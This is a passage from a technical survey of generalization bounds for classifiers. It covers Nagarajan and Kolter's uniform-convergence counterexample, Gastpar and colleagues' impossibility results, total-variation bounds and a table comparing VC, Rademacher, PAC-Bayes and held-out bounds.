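Each input in their example has a few signal features and D noise features, where D is much larger than n. The signal is 2yu, where y is the label (+1 or −1) and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise is Gaussian, with a squared length of about 32. After one pass of gradient descent from zero with a learning rate of 1, the signal weights equal 2nu and the noise weights equal the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

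With n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000, the signal contributes 4y to the output on a new example, and the noise contributes a random number with a standard deviation of about 1. The classifier misclassifies about one new example in 25,000. On a training example, the weights contain a copy of the example's noise vector, which adds about 32y, so the output is about 36y.

Reversing the noise in every training example, while keeping the signals and labels, changes the output to about 4y − 32y = −28y, so the classifier gets every one of these examples wrong. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so the reversed sample is as probable as the original. A uniform bound may exclude a set of samples with probability δ, but the set must be the same for all classifiers. If δ is at most 1/4, some sample and its reversed version both lie outside this set. The classifier learned from the original sample has a risk near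 0 but an empirical risk of 1 on the reversed one, so the uniform bound must be close to 1.

The effect also appeared in a trained network. Nagarajan and Kolter placed two classes on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions and trained a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. Its test error fell as 1/√n. But when they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified every new point, even when it had been trained on about 60,000 points. They conjecture that SGD in general finds boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have tiny distortions around the training points.

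The argument depends on the bound being two-sided. In the linear example, the classifier's empirical risk on the reversed sample is far higher than its true risk. A one-sided bound, which limits only how far the risk exceeds the empirical risk, can still be small here because every classifier in the restricted class has negligible risk. *Failures of Model-dependent Generalization Bounds* likewise interprets the example as a limit on methods for guaranteeing that a classifier is bad. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge the restriction but answer that existing techniques are two-sided in effect, and they extend the result to PAC-Bayes bounds. The example is also consistent with the classical theorem that uniform convergence is necessary for learnability, since uniform convergence can still fail to explain one algorithm's generalization on one distribution, as *On the Generalization Mystery in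 Deep Learning* (2022) notes.

### Limits on any estimate from the training data

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) ask more generally whether any formula that uses the training set and the trained classifier can come close to the true risk for every learning algorithm and every distribution. They prove that none can if the class has VC dimension d and n is at most d/2. For large d, every such formula is wrong by about 1/8 or more in a large share of cases.

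The proof uses d equally likely inputs that the class shatters, with every labelling equally likely to be the true one. One learner happens to be biased towards the true labelling and returns it, so its risk is 0. Another returns a random labelling that fits the sample, and gets about half of the unseen inputs wrong. A sample of size n leaves at least a fraction (d − n)/d of the inputs unseen, so the second learner's risk is typically at least (d − n)/(2d). Both learners have zero training error, and their pairs of sample and classifier follow the same distribution. Any formula computed from these pairs therefore gives the same distribution of estimates for both learners, so for one of them it must be off by at least (d − n)/(4d), which is 1/8 when n = d/2.

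The inputs can be ordinary. Gastpar and colleagues give the example of sampling uniformly from an image data set such as MNIST, with a sample half the size of the set. The problem is impossible because nothing is assumed about how images relate to labels.

Taking into account which algorithm produced the classifier improves a bound less than one might expect. If the class is rich enough, an algorithm that learns some distributions well will fail on others, and the failure can't be detected from the training data. Gastpar and colleagues show this for linear functions modulo 11, a problem with 11 labels. Two different such functions agree on exactly 1/11 of the inputs, so the learner's risk is either 0 or about 0.91. Even with full knowledge of the algorithm, no estimate is within 0.45 of the risk with probability above 0.6, and picking one of the two values by coin flip already succeeds half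 the time. *A Unified Framework for Probability Estimation of Data-Dependent Events* (2026) uses a similar construction with parity functions, which return whether a chosen set of bits has an even or odd sum.

These theorems do not rule out a tight bound for a particular network on photographs. Gastpar and colleagues accept that people disagree about which published bounds the results cover, and about whether tightness in all cases matters. They recommend that anyone proposing a bound for networks with more capacity than data state which distributions or algorithms it is meant for.

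A later paper, *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), also gives a positive result. It proves that tight bounds exist for algorithms whose loss hardly changes when several training examples are removed. It also gives a general criterion, which *Generalization Bounds via Vector-Valued $L_p$ Correlation $V_\alpha$* (2026) summarises as a small variance of the risk given the sample. The sample is fixed and P is random, as in Qi's approach. If the distributions that could have produced the sample would give the trained classifier very different risks, no calculation on the sample can determine which risk is right.

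### Total variation as a bound for the class of all functions

The data-divergence bounds correspond to the extreme case in which the class contains every function. A uniform bound for a class limits the largest difference between P and P̂ over the class's error sets, which are the sets of examples that its classifiers get wrong. The total variation distance is the largest difference over all sets. If there are K possible inputs, each with one correct label, then every set of inputs is the error set of some function, so the total variation distance equals the largest gap of any function.

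The class of all functions on K inputs shatters all K, so its VC dimension is K. Bounding the gap by total variation is therefore uniform convergence for an unrestricted class. Both bounds scale like √(K/n), apart from a logarithm in the VC bound. The direct bound on the L1 distance, used earlier for ten labels, is the same calculation as the union bound for a finite class, applied to the 2^K possible error sets.

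As an example, take ten yes/no features, which give 1,024 possible inputs, and assume that they are equally likely. There are two labels and 60,000 training examples. √(K/n) is 0.13, and the bounds at 95% confidence are:

| Method | Bound on the gap of every function |
|---|---|
| Berend and Kontorovich | 0.070 |
| Union bound over 2^1,024 functions | 0.077 |
| Agrawal's bound and Pinsker's inequality | 0.096 |
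| Rademacher complexity | 0.12 |
| VC dimension | 0.89 |

The average total variation distance is about 0.052, and the Rademacher complexity of the class is 0.104, almost exactly twice that. The VC bound is looser because of its constants and its logarithm.

Complexity bounds improve on this by restricting the class of functions. Linear classifiers on the same ten features have a VC dimension of 11, and their VC bound is 0.13 instead of 0.89. With 784 black-and-white pixels, the VC dimension is 785 for linear classifiers and 2⁷⁸⁴ for all functions. But a restriction helps only if it limits the labelings the class can produce on the sample. A network that can fit any labels on 60,000 images is as unrestricted on those images as the class of all functions. For such networks, the VC bound is about 3.3 and the bound based on data divergence is astronomically large, so neither is useful.

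### What each kind of bound cannot distinguish

A VC bound depends only on the class and the number of examples, so it is the same for correct and random labels, as the University of Washington's *Generalization Theory for Deep Learning* also notes. Empirical Rademacher complexity depends on the training inputs but not on their labels. The Inception network in the table of random-label results has a gap of 90 percentage points on random labels, so any valid bound of either kind for its class must be at least about 0.90, however much its constants are refined. The same bound applies to the correct labels, where the gap is only 14 points. The entropy bounds have the same problem when no image repeats.

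A data-divergence bound depends on the sample and its source but not on the network. The Inception network and the network with three layers of 512 units were trained on the same 50,000 correctly labelled images, and both made no training errors. Their gaps are 14 and 48 points, but D(P̂‖P) is the same for both. It is also the same for the memorising network, which has a gap of 90 points, so a bound that holds for all three must be at least 0.90.

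Choosing a narrower architecture can exclude the memorising network, but it does not separate good and bad networks within one architecture. Zhang and colleagues point out that one can easily make a bad network by adding the test images to the training set with random labels. The resulting network fits the original training data perfectly and fails on the test set. It is less clear how common good solutions are among all those that fit the data. Chen and El Alaoui dispute an earlier claim that good solutions are abundant in a simple model with two Gaussian classes, because the derivation of that claim implicitly assumes that the class centres move further apart as the dimension grows.

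Distinguishing two such networks requires information about their weights or about new examples. PAC-Bayes bounds use information about the weights, and in Dziugaite and Roy's experiment the relative entropy term in the bound was far larger for random labels than for correct ones. Held-out data provide new examples. The table below lists the main bounds, and every valid bound in it that is non-vacuous for images uses one or both kinds of information. "Computable" means that the bound can be calculated from the training sample and the trained network, without further data or knowledge of P.

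| Bound | Depends on | Classifiers covered | Computable | Non-vacuous for images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanov's theorem with Pinsker's inequality, or direct L1 bound | Number of possible examples, n | All | Yes | No |
| Berend and Kontorovich | Rényi entropy of order 1/2 | All | Yes, with the sample's half-norm | No |
| Suzuki and Wang | Rényi entropy of P | Those from symmetric training | No | No |
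| Xu and Mannor; Kawaguchi and colleagues | Number of cells, variation of the loss within them | All, but useful only if the loss varies little within cells | Only if that variation is known | No, for pixel cells |
| Than and Phan | Training error, cells | Only those fixed in advance | Yes | Below 100%, but not valid after training |
| Wasserstein distance | W₁, Lipschitz constant of the loss | All with that constant | No | No |
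| Jin and colleagues | Total cover, smoothness | Networks that fit every training label | No | No |
| Foggo and colleagues | Fitting error ζ, unknown k(m′) | Those from continuous training | No | No |
| Qi and colleagues (2024) | Counts in the sample, number of possible examples | All, on average over a prior for P | Yes | No |
| Qi (2026), with all inputs counted | Number of possible inputs, largest loss | All | No | No |
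| Masegosa and Ortega | Rate function, number of parameters | All settings of a finite-precision network | No | No |
| Van Parys and colleagues | Radius, number of possible examples | All | Yes | No |
| Bennouna and colleagues | Radius, balls needed to cover all examples | All | Yes | No |
| PAC-Bayes | Training error, D(ρ‖π) | Randomised or compressed networks | Yes | Yes |
| Bazinet and colleagues, original network | PAC-Bayes or held-out bound, disagreement with a surrogate | One trained network | No, needs fresh images | Yes |
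| Mutual information | Information in the weights about the sample | One algorithm, on average over samples | No | No, if the network memorises |
| VC dimension | Architecture, n | The whole class | Yes | No, for deep networks |
| Rademacher complexity | Ability to fit random labels | The whole class | Approximately, by experiment | No, for deep networks |
| Spectral-norm margin bound | Weights, margins, n | All networks of one architecture | Yes | No |
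| Hoeffding's inequality on held-out data | Number of held-out examples | One classifier fixed in advance | No, needs fresh labelled examples | Yes |
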